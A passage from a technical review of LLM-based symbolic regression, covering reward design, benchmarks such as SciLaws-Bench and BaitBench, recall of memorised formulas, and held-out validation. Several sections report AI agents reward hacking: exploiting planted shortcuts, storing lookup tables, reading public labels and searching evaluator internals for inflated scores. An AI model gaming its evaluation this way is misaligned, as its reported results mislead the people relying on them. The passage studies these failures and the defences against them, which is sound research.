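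Weighting formulas by rank restores the learning signal but does not make it more accurate. An overfitted formula that outscores the law by any margin gets the larger weight. Near misses can also outweigh the law by outnumbering it. If the law ranks first in a batch of 50 and near misses fill the other 49 places, the near misses together get about 96% of the total weight.

### Training a language model on other equations

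DSR and CADSR train a network on the same dataset they are used to explain. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) instead trains a language model on 1,024 invented problems and tests it on different ones. The model therefore cannot learn the noise in a particular test dataset during training, but it can learn habits that earn high rewards in general.

The language model works as an agent. It writes code to examine the data, proposes equations with blank constants, and receives the error of each after BFGS has fitted up to ten constants. During training it has up to twenty turns per problem. The reward depends on the best equation it tried, measured by the average percentage error, s, on data that the model cannot see:

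R = (log 100% − log s) / (log 100% − log 0.1%),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Each tenfold cut in error, from 100% down to 0.1%, earns a third of the total. Xia and colleagues also tried a reward that rises in steps. The table compares both with the DSR reward, treating the error as an NRMSE for DSR and as an average percentage error for the other two.

| Error | DSR reward | Log-scaled reward | Stepped reward |
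|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% raises the log-scaled reward by 0.333 but the DSR reward by only 0.009, so the log-scaled reward separates a rough fit from a close one much better. But it is flat below 0.1%, so an exact law and an approximation with an error of 0.05% both receive a reward of 1.

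The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), adds to the effect of the flat region. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the update makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all eight have errors below 0.1%, they all earn a reward of 1 and the model learns nothing from that problem, even if only one of them found the law. This is much like a tail barrier, and ranking the attempts by reward could not fix it because the rewards are equal.

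Keeping the reward data hidden prevents the model from earning a high reward by memorising the points it sees. But if the hidden points cover the same range as the visible ones, an equation that accurately imitates the true one throughout that range still earns full reward. The reward also does not penalise length, so the ten-constant limit is the only direct restraint on complexity.

Xia and colleagues tested the trained model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 129 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. An equation counted as accurate if its predictions were within 1% of the true values at all but the worst 5% of test points. Training raised the share of accurate equations from 32.3% to 40.9% with the log-scaled reward and to 37.2% with the stepped one. The stepped reward did better in biology (33.3% compared with 29.2%), but biology had only 24 problems. Accuracy also improved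 on inputs outside the range of the data, which suggests that the model learned to do more than fit points within that range.

Three other Qwen models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, also improved overall, by about 5 to 10 percentage points, but in biology the smallest model's share of accurate equations fell from 16.7% to 4.2%. These figures measure accuracy. Xia and colleagues measured exact recovery only on larger, untrained models, where it was far lower than accuracy, at 7 to 8%.

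### Penalties for broken rules and small terms

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, train a language model during the search itself. Their system, PiT-PO, builds on LLM-SR, which shows a fixed language model its best equations so far and asks for better ones. PiT-PO also updates the model's weights with GRPO, using groups of four equations. The reward for each equation is

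−log(MSE) − 0.005 × (number of nodes) − penalties for broken rules,

where MSE is the mean squared error. Inconsistent units cost 1, a function that is not smooth costs 0.5, and each broken rule from the field of study costs 0.5. For turbulent flow, for example, one such rule requires certain stresses to vanish at a wall.

Because the reward uses the logarithm of the error, only ratios of errors matter, so changing the unit of y does not change which equation scores best. In PySR, by contrast, the effect of the fixed penalty of 1,000 for inconsistent units depends on the unit of y. The penalty here is 1, so if the logarithm is natural, a formula with inconsistent units scores better than a consistent one of the same length when its MSE is more than 2.7 times lower. With noisy data, a wrong formula rarely fits that much better than the true law, so the penalty should work. With nearly noise-free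 data, the MSEs of two wrong formulas can differ by many powers of ten, and the penalty makes little difference.

The length penalty is weak when there are few data points. A useless term with four nodes adds a penalty of 0.02. With 100 noisy points, about 16% of such terms reduce the MSE enough to offset their penalty, compared with about 3% under BIC.

PiT-PO applies the penalties for broken rules only after an equation's MSE has fallen below a thousandth of its initial level, so that strict rules do not block the early search. Near that threshold, the network can get a higher reward for writing a worse-fitting formula than for a better-fitting one that breaks the same rule. Suppose a formula with inconsistent units has an MSE just above the threshold, and a change halves that error. The better fit adds about 0.7 to the reward, but the formula now incurs the penalty of 1, so its total reward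 falls.

PiT-PO also penalizes individual terms. A reward for the whole equation treats all its symbols alike, so a useless term in a good equation becomes more likely along with the rest. PiT-PO therefore identifies terms whose coefficient, b, is at most 1% of the sum of all the coefficients' sizes. If |b| is below 1, it subtracts −0.5 log|b| from the learning signal for the symbols in that term. The deduction is about 3.5 for a coefficient of 0.001, while the signal from the whole equation cannot exceed about 1.7 in a group of four, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. As a result, the network learns to avoid that term even when it belongs to the best equation in the group.

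A theorem motivates this rule. It assumes that the law is a sum of terms from a known list and that every true coefficient has a size between A and B. If the terms are uncorrelated over the data, a term whose fitted coefficient is smaller than A cannot belong to the law. Correlation between the terms lowers this limit by an amount that depends on its strength. PiT-PO's 1% rule uses neither A nor the correlations, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

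The rule can penalise a real term because of the unit chosen for a variable. In the law y = 2x + 0.003x², with x between 0 and 1,000 metres, the second term contributes 3,000 at x = 1,000 and the first only 2,000. Yet 0.003 is about 0.15% of the sum of the coefficients, so PiT-PO treats the second term as redundant and deducts 2.9. With x in kilometres, the same law is y = 2,000x + 3,000x², and neither term is penalised. Scaling every term by its typical size over the data would remove this dependence on units.

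Dividing by the spread of the rewards can also make GRPO learn from noise in the data. If four equations differ in MSE by only 1% or 2%, their rewards are almost equal, but GRPO scales the differences up as if they were large. A formula that fits slightly more of the noise than the true law does can then influence the network as strongly as a real improvement. The ranks in CADSR have the same drawback.

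In tests with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, PiT-PO found more correct structures than LLM-SR in every group of problems:

| Problems | LLM-SR | PiT-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics equations | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Chemistry | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Biology | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Physics | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Materials science | 4.1% | 12.0% |

In total, this is about eleven more correct structures in roughly 240 problems. PiT-PO also had a lower error than LLM-SR when both ran for about seven hours. Removing either the penalties for broken rules or those for small terms increased the error, especially outside the range of the data. That test measured only error, so it is unclear how much each penalty helped find the right structures.

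A flat reward can fail to distinguish the true equation from a close approximation. On a simulated oscillator, LLM-SR with the language model Mixtral found an incorrect equation whose predictions were within 0.1% at every test point, with an NMSE of about 10⁻¹¹. Only PiT-PO found the true equation, with an NMSE below 10⁻³⁰. SR-Scientist's reward would give both equations the full score of 1 on those points. PiT-PO's fit term separates them by about 45, but only because the data were free of noise. With even 1% noise, both equations would have almost the same error.

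## Language models that write equations as code

PiT-PO and SR-Scientist both have a language model write each formula as a short computer program. Code can express more than an expression tree, which gives a search new ways to fit data without finding a law. A language model may also have learned the correct formula in training, before it is given any data to fit.

### The LLM-SR loop

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, introduced the loop that PiT-PO builds on. The user describes the problem and its variables in words, for example the position and velocity of a damped oscillator. The system then repeats four steps:

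1. It builds a prompt from the description, the code that will score the answer, and a few of the best functions so far. The first prompt contains only a simple linear formula as an example.
2. The language model writes several new functions of the form f(x, params), where params is a list of constants left blank. The system discards any function that crashes or runs too long.
3. An optimiser, either BFGS or Adam, fits the constants. The function's score is its mean squared error with the sign reversed.
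4. The system stores the function if it beats the best score so far on its "island", one of several separate populations that keep the search varied.

To choose examples for the next prompt, the system picks an island at random and favours functions with higher scores. Among functions with the same score, it favours shorter ones. The score includes no complexity penalty, so length has no other effect.

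The storage rule can therefore exclude the intended law when the data are noisy. If an island already holds an overfitted function with a lower error than the law's, it cannot store the law, even if the language model later writes it.

### What code can hold that a tree cannot

In an expression tree, every constant takes up a node, so a penalty on the number of nodes applies to constants too. A Python function can also contain loops, conditions and lists, and a single line can use any number of constants.

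One way to exploit this is to store a table of constants. A function can divide the range of x into ten equal intervals and return params[k] when x is in interval k. If the law is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, the best ten constants give an R² of 0.988, and the best hundred give 0.9999. The same line of code can look up ten constants or a thousand, so limiting the code's length does not limit the table's size. If there are enough measurements in each interval, the table also predicts new points between 0 and 1 well. But at x = 2, a ten-entry table that uses its last constant beyond x = 1 predicts about 0.9, while the law gives 4.

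A one-line loop can also add up forty sine waves with fitted amplitudes. As an expression tree, the same formula would need well over a hundred nodes, far more than PySR's default limit of 30.

When data are divided into groups, a program has another way to store answers. Many laws have the same form in every group but different constants, such as a formula for how crystals bend light, whose constants differ for each crystal. A program that receives the group's number can store a separate set of constants, or even a separate table, for each group. Without the number, it may still recognise the group from an input whose value differs between groups.

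### SciLaws-Bench and its anti-hacking check

Huang and colleagues designed SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark from September 2026, with such programs in mind. It has 118 problems from six scientific disciplines, with data and formulas drawn from 381 papers. In 66 problems, one set of constants applies to all the data. In the other 52, the data is divided into groups whose constants can differ. They tested 14 language models on every problem in two settings.

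In the first setting, SciLaws-Real, the model receives a fixed set of scientific data and submits a formula, which the evaluator tests on held-out data. A formula that does as well as the best published one scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. On problems scored by an error measure, a formula with half the published formula's error scores 0.75, and one with twice the error scores 0.

In the second setting, SciLaws-Parallel, the model starts with no data and runs experiments on a simulator, in at most ten batches. The simulator follows a hidden law, which is a published formula with a structural change. For example, one hidden law adds a term for the energy that the ground absorbs to a formula for earthquake shaking. The simulator's noise is based on the scatter in the real data, scaled down where necessary to at most about a tenth of the variance. A judge compares the structure of the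 submitted formula with that of the hidden law and ignores the formula's accuracy, so a table of simulator outputs would receive almost no credit.

The submission rules restrict how a program can store constants. Each task sets a maximum number, such as eight for a task on the proton's electric form factor, which has 37 training points. In problems with groups, the function never receives the group's number, and the evaluator tests it on groups that were absent from the training data. The evaluator refits a few declared constants on part of each new group's data and scores the formula on the rest. In one optics task, the training data cover 11 crystals and the test covers three others, so storing values for the 11 doesn't improve the test score. The environment in which the models analyse data also blocks access to files, the network and the internals of the running program. The scheduling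 program described earlier searched those internals for its evaluator's functions.

The language model GPT-5.4-mini then checks each real-data submission by reading its code and running tests on it. A submission fails if it contains large lists of numbers, tables keyed by input values, averages copied from the data, stored profiles of groups or too many constants. Failure sets the formula's scientific validity score to zero but leaves its fit score unchanged. Qwen3.7-Max's nuclear-physics formula with the nonexistent resonance peak failed the check but kept its fit score of 0.73, the best on that task.

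| Share of real-data tasks that failed the check | Models |
|---|---|
| 0% | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash |
| 0.8% | GPT-6, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
| 1.7% | GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini |
| 2.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 3.4% | Qwen3.7-Max, GPT-5-mini |
| 4.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4-mini |
| 5.1% | GLM-5.2 |
| 6.8% | Kimi K3 |
| 9.3% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

These percentages amount to 53 failures in 1,652 attempts, or 3.2%. Each model tried each task once, so the gap between 0.8% and 2.5% is only two tasks. At such low rates, the judge's mistakes matter. Its verdicts matched the experts' majority on 92% of all validity items, but Huang and colleagues do not report its accuracy on the anti-hacking item separately. If it wrongly failed 3% of the formulas that complied with that item, those errors alone would account for almost the whole average. It could also have missed some violations.

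### A higher rate with planted shortcuts

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of data-modelling task with synthetic data. They planted a shortcut in each that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. They report a rate of 57.1% for seven AI agents.

In the first kind, every sample belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the target is

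y = β·x + b + noise.

The offset b is fixed for each entity and unrelated to the inputs x. Because the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, a program can estimate b by averaging each entity's training values. The hidden test contains only new entities, so these averages are useless there. In the second kind of task, each public test sample has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same y. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest program can beat about 50% only by luck.

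Two language models judged whether each final program's improvement came from a shortcut. They classified 82.5% of runs as reward hacking on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. Rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of this behaviour is arguably ordinary modelling. A statistician who expects to see the same entities again would normally estimate an offset for each one. The instructions also asked only for a better public score in half the runs, while in the other half they warned against several shortcuts, including overlap between entities. The rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it, so the missing warning explains only a small part of the total. In most of the runs judged to be reward hacking, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its own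 method.

BaitBench's 57.1% is not comparable with the figures from SciLaws-Bench. Every BaitBench task contained a planted shortcut, and agents could see the public test data and check their public score repeatedly. SciLaws-Bench had no planted shortcuts and kept its test data hidden. BaitBench also accepted any program that made predictions, while SciLaws-Bench required a formula with a limited number of constants.

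The two benchmarks also measure different things. The BaitBench judges, who could see the hidden test results, assessed whether an improvement was genuine. SciLaws-Bench checks for constants outside the declared law, so a formula that overfits within the limit passes. DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested in both studies, and its rate was 55.3% in BaitBench and 0.8% (one task in 118) in SciLaws-Bench, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole difference.

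### Recall as a second route to a high score

A language model can also score well by writing down a formula it remembers from its training data. The equation may be exactly right, but the score is not evidence that the system could find a law nobody knows yet.

Shojaee and colleagues found signs of recall when they tested LLM-SR on the Feynman physics equations. One sign was perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model faces at each step, so a perplexity of 1 means it was certain of every word. Mixtral-8x7B's answers had lower perplexity on the Feynman problems than on four problems that the researchers had designed to be unfamiliar. One of those was an oscillator with the law

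dv/dt = F sin(ωx) − αv³ − βx³ − γxv − x cos(x),

where x is position and v is velocity. With GPT-3.5, the error on Feynman problems also fell sharply, reaching a low level within 20 rounds.

Neither sign is conclusive. Short formulas in a familiar style would have low perplexity even if the model had never seen those exact formulas, and error also falls quickly on easy problems. A better test would compare familiar and unfamiliar equations of the same size.

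### LLM-SRBench and the doubts about its transformed half

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, made such a comparison. Their benchmark has 239 problems in two parts.

The first part, LSR-Transform, contains 111 rearranged Feynman equations. The researchers chose one of an equation's inputs as the new output and solved for it with algebra software. The law of gravity, for instance, could become a formula for the distance between two bodies, given the force and the masses. They kept the rearranged equations within the original set's range of lengths and removed any that a language model could solve without data.

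The second part, LSR-Synth, has 128 problems (Xia and colleagues count 129) that combine standard terms with invented ones. For example, a standard term for the rate of a chemical reaction is −kA², where A is a concentration, and an invented one is kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o proposed the terms and judged their novelty, a numerical solver checked that the equations had solutions, and two experts reviewed the results.

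The rearranged equations were, on average across all the systems tested, much harder than original Feynman equations with the same number of nodes. This is stronger evidence of recall than perplexity is, because equation size cannot explain the gap. Rearranging could still make an equation harder in other ways, for example by introducing a square root.

LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best result on LSR-Transform, where it found 31.5% of the structures. The same combination found about 13% of the structures in LSR-Synth. Without any data, the three language models found only 2% to 7% of the rearranged equations, partly because the researchers had already removed the problems that a model could solve that way.

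Close predictions were much more common than correct equation structures. On the materials science problems, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini predicted within 10% of the true values on 88% of problems but found the correct structure on 20%. GPT-4o-mini is now old, but newer language models show a similar gap. SR-Scientist with GPT-OSS-120B predicted within 1% on 63.6% of the LSR-Synth problems and recovered the exact equation on 7.0%.

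Xia and colleagues left LSR-Transform out of their evaluation of SR-Scientist because they suspected that models still remembered some of its equations. On nearly half of the problems, the error was already small after the first iteration. This is a reason to suspect recall but does not prove it, because one iteration of SR-Scientist allows up to 25 turns of analysis and fitting, which may be enough to find a short formula from the data. A small error also does not show that the equation was right. However, a model that remembers the original formula can rearrange it with simple algebra, and removing the problems that older models solved may not have prevented this.

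*A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM-SR with direct generation, in which a language model writes equations without LLM-SR's search. The table shows the share of problems with predictions within 1%, ignoring the worst 5% of points. The LSR-Synth figures are averages over its four sciences.

| Language model | LSR-Transform, direct | LSR-Transform, LLM-SR | LSR-Synth, direct | LSR-Synth, LLM-SR |
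|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 34.2% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.3% | 26.1% | 17.5% | 19.3% |

With Llama, the search tripled accuracy on the invented equations but made no difference on the rearranged ones, as expected if the model had already memorized many of them. With Qwen, accuracy rose by about two points on both, so the evidence for this is mixed.

### Familiar formulas and added terms

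Huang and colleagues measured recall directly. They gave each language model the names, units and typical ranges of a problem's variables, but no data, and asked five times for the standard formula. They counted the formula as recalled if at least three of the five answers had the same structure as the best published one.

On average, the fourteen models recalled 31.7% of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most (44.1%) and GPT-4o-mini the fewest (15.3%). All fourteen recalled 11 of the formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law for light absorption, and no model recalled any of another 46. In the same test, the models recalled a much higher share of the Feynman equations. GPT-6, for example, recalled 76.0% of those, compared with 33.9% of the SciLaws-Bench formulas.

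The researchers then compared these results with performance on the simulator, where the hidden law was an altered version of a published formula. The models recovered at least the published form in 92% of attempts on the 11 most familiar problems and in 61% on the 46 problems that no model had recalled. They recovered the full altered law in only 12% to 13% of attempts, regardless of familiarity. On the Beer–Lambert problem, all fourteen models found the published form, but none found the full altered law.

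Familiarity thus helped models recover the published part of the law, but it did not raise how often they found the whole law. Attempts that recovered the published form also found the full law about 14% of the time on familiar problems and about 20% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A well-known formula might encourage a model to stop looking too soon, but with only 11 familiar problems, the difference could also come from the particular terms added to them.

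The models' results varied widely around the averages. GPT-6 recovered the full law on 42% of all problems and on 39% of those that no model had recalled, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered it. GPT-6 can therefore often find a new term from data, including in unfamiliar settings.

Recalling a published formula also earns only a limited score on the real data, because a formula that matches the best published one gets 0.5. On the familiar problems, 49% of submissions scored about 0.5 and 12% beat the published formula. On the unfamiliar problems, 16% scored about 0.5 and 36% beat the published formula. Well-known formulas may also be harder to beat because scientists have already refined them.

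### When recall is legitimate

A language model's knowledge can help it search for equations, just as a chemist who sees adsorption level off with pressure can reasonably try the Langmuir equation from memory. Shojaee and colleagues removed parts of LLM-SR one at a time and found that the description of the problem in words was essential to its performance. If an engineer needs a reliable formula for a known effect, it doesn't matter whether the formula came from memory, as long as it passes tests on the engineer's own data.

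Recall becomes a problem when someone uses the result to support a further claim. If a model learned a law in training, its answer is not an independent rediscovery, just as a rule used in the search cannot also confirm the result. Success on famous equations also does not show that a system can find new ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes this point about standard benchmarks and calls for tests on novel systems.

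Hiding variable names would make recall harder, but it would also make it harder for the model to use the knowledge that makes language models useful. Altering the law, as in SciLaws-Parallel, is a better compromise because the model can use what it knows about the published formula but needs data to find the added term.

### Flawed verifiers and the screening of candidates

Searches over general programs have a longer record of exploited evaluators than equation discovery does. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and described a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in a problem's setup instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because verifiers checked only separate points when a condition had to hold over a whole range, such as a function being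 positive everywhere. An equation with a pole between two data points exploits the same kind of gap. Other loopholes arose because the evaluation relied partly on cheap language models, which gave unreliable answers. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in geometry, also reports apparently perfect scores that were due to weak tests or a scoring defect.

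When a search builds on its best programs, one flawed evaluation can affect everything that follows. LLM-SR, for example, groups the functions on an island by score and draws its prompt examples from a group chosen with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the group's score and τ is a temperature setting. Suppose an island holds nine legitimate functions with slightly different errors, all close to 0.3, and one that gets zero error through a trick. Because their scores differ, each function forms its own group. With τ = 0.1, the system chooses the function with the trick about 69% of the time, and the language model will tend to imitate it. Screening only the final answer would be too late to prevent this.

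*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that screens every candidate program during the search. One AI agent improves a program and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that it flags as exploits cannot become parents of later ones.

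The researchers tested Vesper on a standard puzzle, packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634. Without the reviewer, the top recorded score in searches with GPT-5.2-codex was above 10 billion, which is impossible. The table gives the best scores with and without the reviewer, excluding scores above 3 from the searches without it. In some searches, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

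| Language model | Database | Flagged programs | Best without reviewer | Best with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |

Once the impossible scores were gone, the reviewer never improved the best result. It also used part of a fixed computing budget, so the search produced fewer programs, with no benefit when there were no exploits to catch. With only two runs in each row, some of the differences may be chance. Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they compared only two models with the reviewer turned on. SciLaws-Bench shows no such trend. GPT-6 had the best fit scores there and one of the lowest failure rates.

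Rejecting programs with implausibly high scores takes less compute than screening them with a second agent. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* did this for its scheduling task. Genuine programs scored about 0.01 at most and exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. Such a limit misses exploits with modest scores and would also discard a real breakthrough.

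The noise level can be used to judge whether an equation's training error is implausibly low. A fixed formula with five constants, fitted to 100 points, should have a training error about 5% below the noise variance on average. An error of half the noise variance would suggest a hidden table or a very large number of fitted constants. This check doesn't work on noise-free data, because the exact law and a program that has tampered with the evaluator both have an error of zero. In that case, a person or a second agent has to read the code.

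Zhao and colleagues' system, A-SR, uses the same language model in four roles. One of these, a reviewer, checks for invalid code, badly used constants and numerical instability before proposing the next equation. It is meant to catch faulty equations, not deliberate storage of data. With Llama-3.1-8B, A-SR predicted within 1% on 48.3% of the LSR-Synth problems, compared with 25.8% for the best earlier method.

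Code review of either kind can find a table or a call to the evaluator, but not a wrong formula that fits by accident, such as the polynomial that imitates two sines, because nothing in its code looks suspicious. A fixed program could do much of the review for tables and long lists of constants by rejecting lists, loops and conditions, converting the remaining code to an expression tree and counting the constants. The search would then lose the extra freedom that code provides, including the use of conditions for laws that change form at a threshold.

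## What held-out data catches and what repeated use does to it

A search can't fit the noise in measurements it doesn't use, so scientists usually check a discovered equation by holding back some data and testing how well the equation predicts it. The choice of held-out measurements affects which wrong equations the check exposes. The check also gets weaker each time its result influences the search.

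### Training, validation and test data

Dabhi and Chaudhary recommend dividing the data into three parts. The program fits constants and scores candidates on the training data, then uses the validation data to choose among the equations the search has produced. The test data serve only to estimate how well the chosen equation predicts, and that estimate is reliable only the first time they are used. The validation data can't provide a reliable estimate because the equation that scores best on them has usually done so partly by luck.

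*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) describes a language-model search that uses 3,200 of its 4,000 training measurements to fit and score structures, and the other 800 to set the width of the error bars around its predictions. The search doesn't use the two test sets, one inside the training range and one beyond it. The program also compares the candidate equations' predictions at some inputs just beyond the training range for which it has no measured y. If the predictions disagree strongly, at least some of the candidates must be wrong outside the range, and this check uses no test data.

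### What each kind of split tests

Holding out random points from the same range works well against fitted noise. In the earlier pool of a thousand wrong formulas, about six beat the law on 100 points by luck. On 100 fresh points, each of the six has a 0.6% chance of beating it, so the chance that at least one does is about 4%.

Points held out at random can't expose a wrong law that agrees with the true one throughout the sampled range, such as the polynomial that imitates two sines. Several kinds of formula can agree this closely, as they do on the proton task in the benchmark of Huang and colleagues. The task asks for a ratio that describes the proton's charge as a function of Q², the square of the momentum transferred in a collision. The training data cover Q² from 0.007 to 1.83 and the test data from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini fitted six kinds of formula, all with a training error of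 about 0.012, but at Q² = 5.85 their predictions ranged from 0.088 to 1.02. All six would have scored about equally on a random split of the training data.

The formula it submitted had the third-best fit score of the fourteen models. Eight models scored zero, meaning their error was at least twice that of the best published formula. Seven of those eight had passed every check of scientific validity.

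A random split can miss even a model that only stores its training data. If an instrument records a pendulum 100 times a second, most held-out points have a training point a hundredth of a second away on each side, so a table of training values will predict them well.

Other splits keep back whole regions, periods or groups:

| Data kept back | What the split can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
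| Random points, same range | Fitted noise | A wrong law that agrees throughout the range |
| Inputs beyond the range | A local approximation | A wrong law that behaves the same way at large inputs |
| Later times | Errors that build up in a simulation | Almost any damped equation, once the system is at rest |
| New starting points | Terms that suit only the recorded states | Errors in states that no test trajectory visits |
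| Changed system parameters | Formulas that suit one setting of the system | Errors that appear only under larger changes |
| Whole groups | Values stored for known groups | A flexible formula with constants refitted to each group |

*OrthoReg* (2026), a study of equations of motion combined with neural networks, reports results separately for ordinary test trajectories, later times, new starting points and changed parameters. It chooses its settings on a validation set that shares no data with these tests.

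Testing formulas on a wider range of inputs often gives very different results. In *SURFACEBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of equations for surfaces, many discovered formulas fitted well between −5 and 5 but were inaccurate outside that range. Garmaev and colleagues therefore use separate test sets inside and outside the training range.

However, *ERBench* (2026) warns that data from outside the range can also fail to separate two models. For example, 1 − e^(−x) and tanh(x) both level off at 1. They differ by 0.13 at x = 1 but by less than 0.0001 at x = 10, so a test on large inputs would hardly distinguish them.

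The optics task of Huang and colleagues uses a group split, training on 11 crystals and testing on three others, including cadmium selenide and titanium dioxide. The formula must give a crystal's refractive index, which measures how strongly it bends light, as a function of the wavelength λ. The split makes stored values useless and exposes a structure that happens to suit only the 11 training crystals.

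The test is a weaker check on the formula's structure, because the evaluator refits some constants for each new crystal. The best published formula for this task is a four-term Cauchy series, a sum of powers of the wavelength. Physical models of a resonance contain a term such as B/(λ² − C). Far from the resonance, this term equals B/λ² + BC/λ⁴ + …, so a series with enough refitted constants can approximate it for any crystal.

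The evidence is also limited because the test has only three crystals, however many wavelengths it includes. If an equation with the wrong structure had an even chance of fitting each new crystal, it would fit all three one time in eight.

### Ten thousand equations and one validation set

Suppose a program compares 10,000 equally good equations on one validation set. Each score differs from the equation's true expected error by a chance amount, whose typical size is the standard error. If these amounts are independent and normally distributed, the best-scoring equation will look, on average, about 3.85 standard errors better than it is. This figure grows slowly with the number of equations, from 2.5 for 100 to 4.9 for a million. The inequality that Nomura and colleagues use to bound the error added by choosing a structure gives an upper limit on this average of √(2 ln 10,000) = 4.3 standard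 errors for 10,000 equations. The effect is smaller in a pool of near-copies, because the chance errors of similar equations are correlated.

If the equations are equally good, choosing among them does no harm, and only the reported error is wrong. If the pool also contains the law, a wrong equation can beat it by luck. For example, the pool might contain the law and 10,000 wrong formulas like the earlier ones. On 100 points, each wrong formula's total squared error exceeds the law's by 25σ² on average, with a standard deviation of 10σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The luckiest formula does about 38.5σ² better than its average and so beats the law by about 13.5σ², but on fresh points it would lose by 25σ² on average.

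A separate test set would reveal the winner's true error but would not recover the law. More validation data would help, because the average gap between the law and a competing equation grows in proportion to the number of points, while chance variation in that gap grows only with the square root of that number. The law typically overtakes the luckiest of the 10,000 candidates at about 240 points.

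*Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* reports the case mentioned earlier, in which choosing the most frequent formula worked better than choosing by validation error. The final population had 2,000 equations and there were only 100 validation points, so lucky validation scores may explain part of the difference. On many datasets, the most frequent formula did nearly as well as the best formula that could have been chosen using the test data.

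Machine learning researchers have found the same problem in choosing a program's settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls it "overtuning" when heavy optimisation of noisy validation scores selects settings that do worse on test data. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) adds that the effect may become visible only after many evaluations.

### When the search sees the validation score

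In the example above, all 10,000 equations existed before the program scored any of them on the validation data. A search that receives a validation score after every change can overfit that data more, even with far fewer scores.

Suppose a program starts from the correct law and tries adding small useless terms, each of which changes the predictions by 0.1σ (root mean square) and is uncorrelated with the others. It scores each term with a plus sign and a minus sign on the same 100 validation points, and keeps the better version if it lowers the error. It keeps about 62% of the terms. After it has tried 50 terms, using 100 validation scores, the total squared error is about 40σ² lower than the law's. On 100 fresh points, it would be about 31σ² higher. The validation score therefore understates the error on fresh data by about 70σ², compared with 38.5σ² for a single choice from 10,000 formulas.

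The damage is greater than in a single comparison, where only the luckiest formula counts. Here the program keeps every lucky term and builds on it, so the gains add up. A length penalty would reject an equation with 31 extra terms, but code can fit those terms in a short loop.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a related failure in searches run by language models, where the search adapts to its evaluation and writes the result into the program's code. Leading models did this without being prompted to act as attackers.

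In BaitBench's coin-flip task, Prasad and colleagues let agents check their public score repeatedly. The smallest version had 20 public labels, so the best of 100 random guessers would score about 77%. The largest had 20,000, so the best would score about 51%. In runs on this task that the judges classified as reward hacking, the median accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on the public data than on the hidden data, compared with 0.5 points in the other runs. Agents often read the public labels directly, so repeated scoring was not the only cause of this gap. The judges also saw the hidden scores, so the gap is not independent evidence that they classified the runs correctly. Across all three tasks, the share of runs classified as reward hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 samples to 47.9% with 100,000.

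Using validation data only to decide when to stop a search is a milder kind of feedback. *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* describes one measure of overfitting that could be used this way. Under this measure, there is no overfitting while the validation score is better than the training score or better than every earlier validation score. Otherwise, overfitting is the amount by which the gap between the two scores has grown since the best earlier generation. A program that stops on this basis chooses one generation out of perhaps hundreds. Dabhi and Chaudhary object that the measure also depends on how the user split the data.

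### Fresh data and sealed tests

New measurements are the most reliable remedy, if the scientist fixes the equation before collecting them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a guarantee under the same condition for AI agents that modify themselves. It divides a permitted probability of error among the candidate updates and requires a fresh sample for each.

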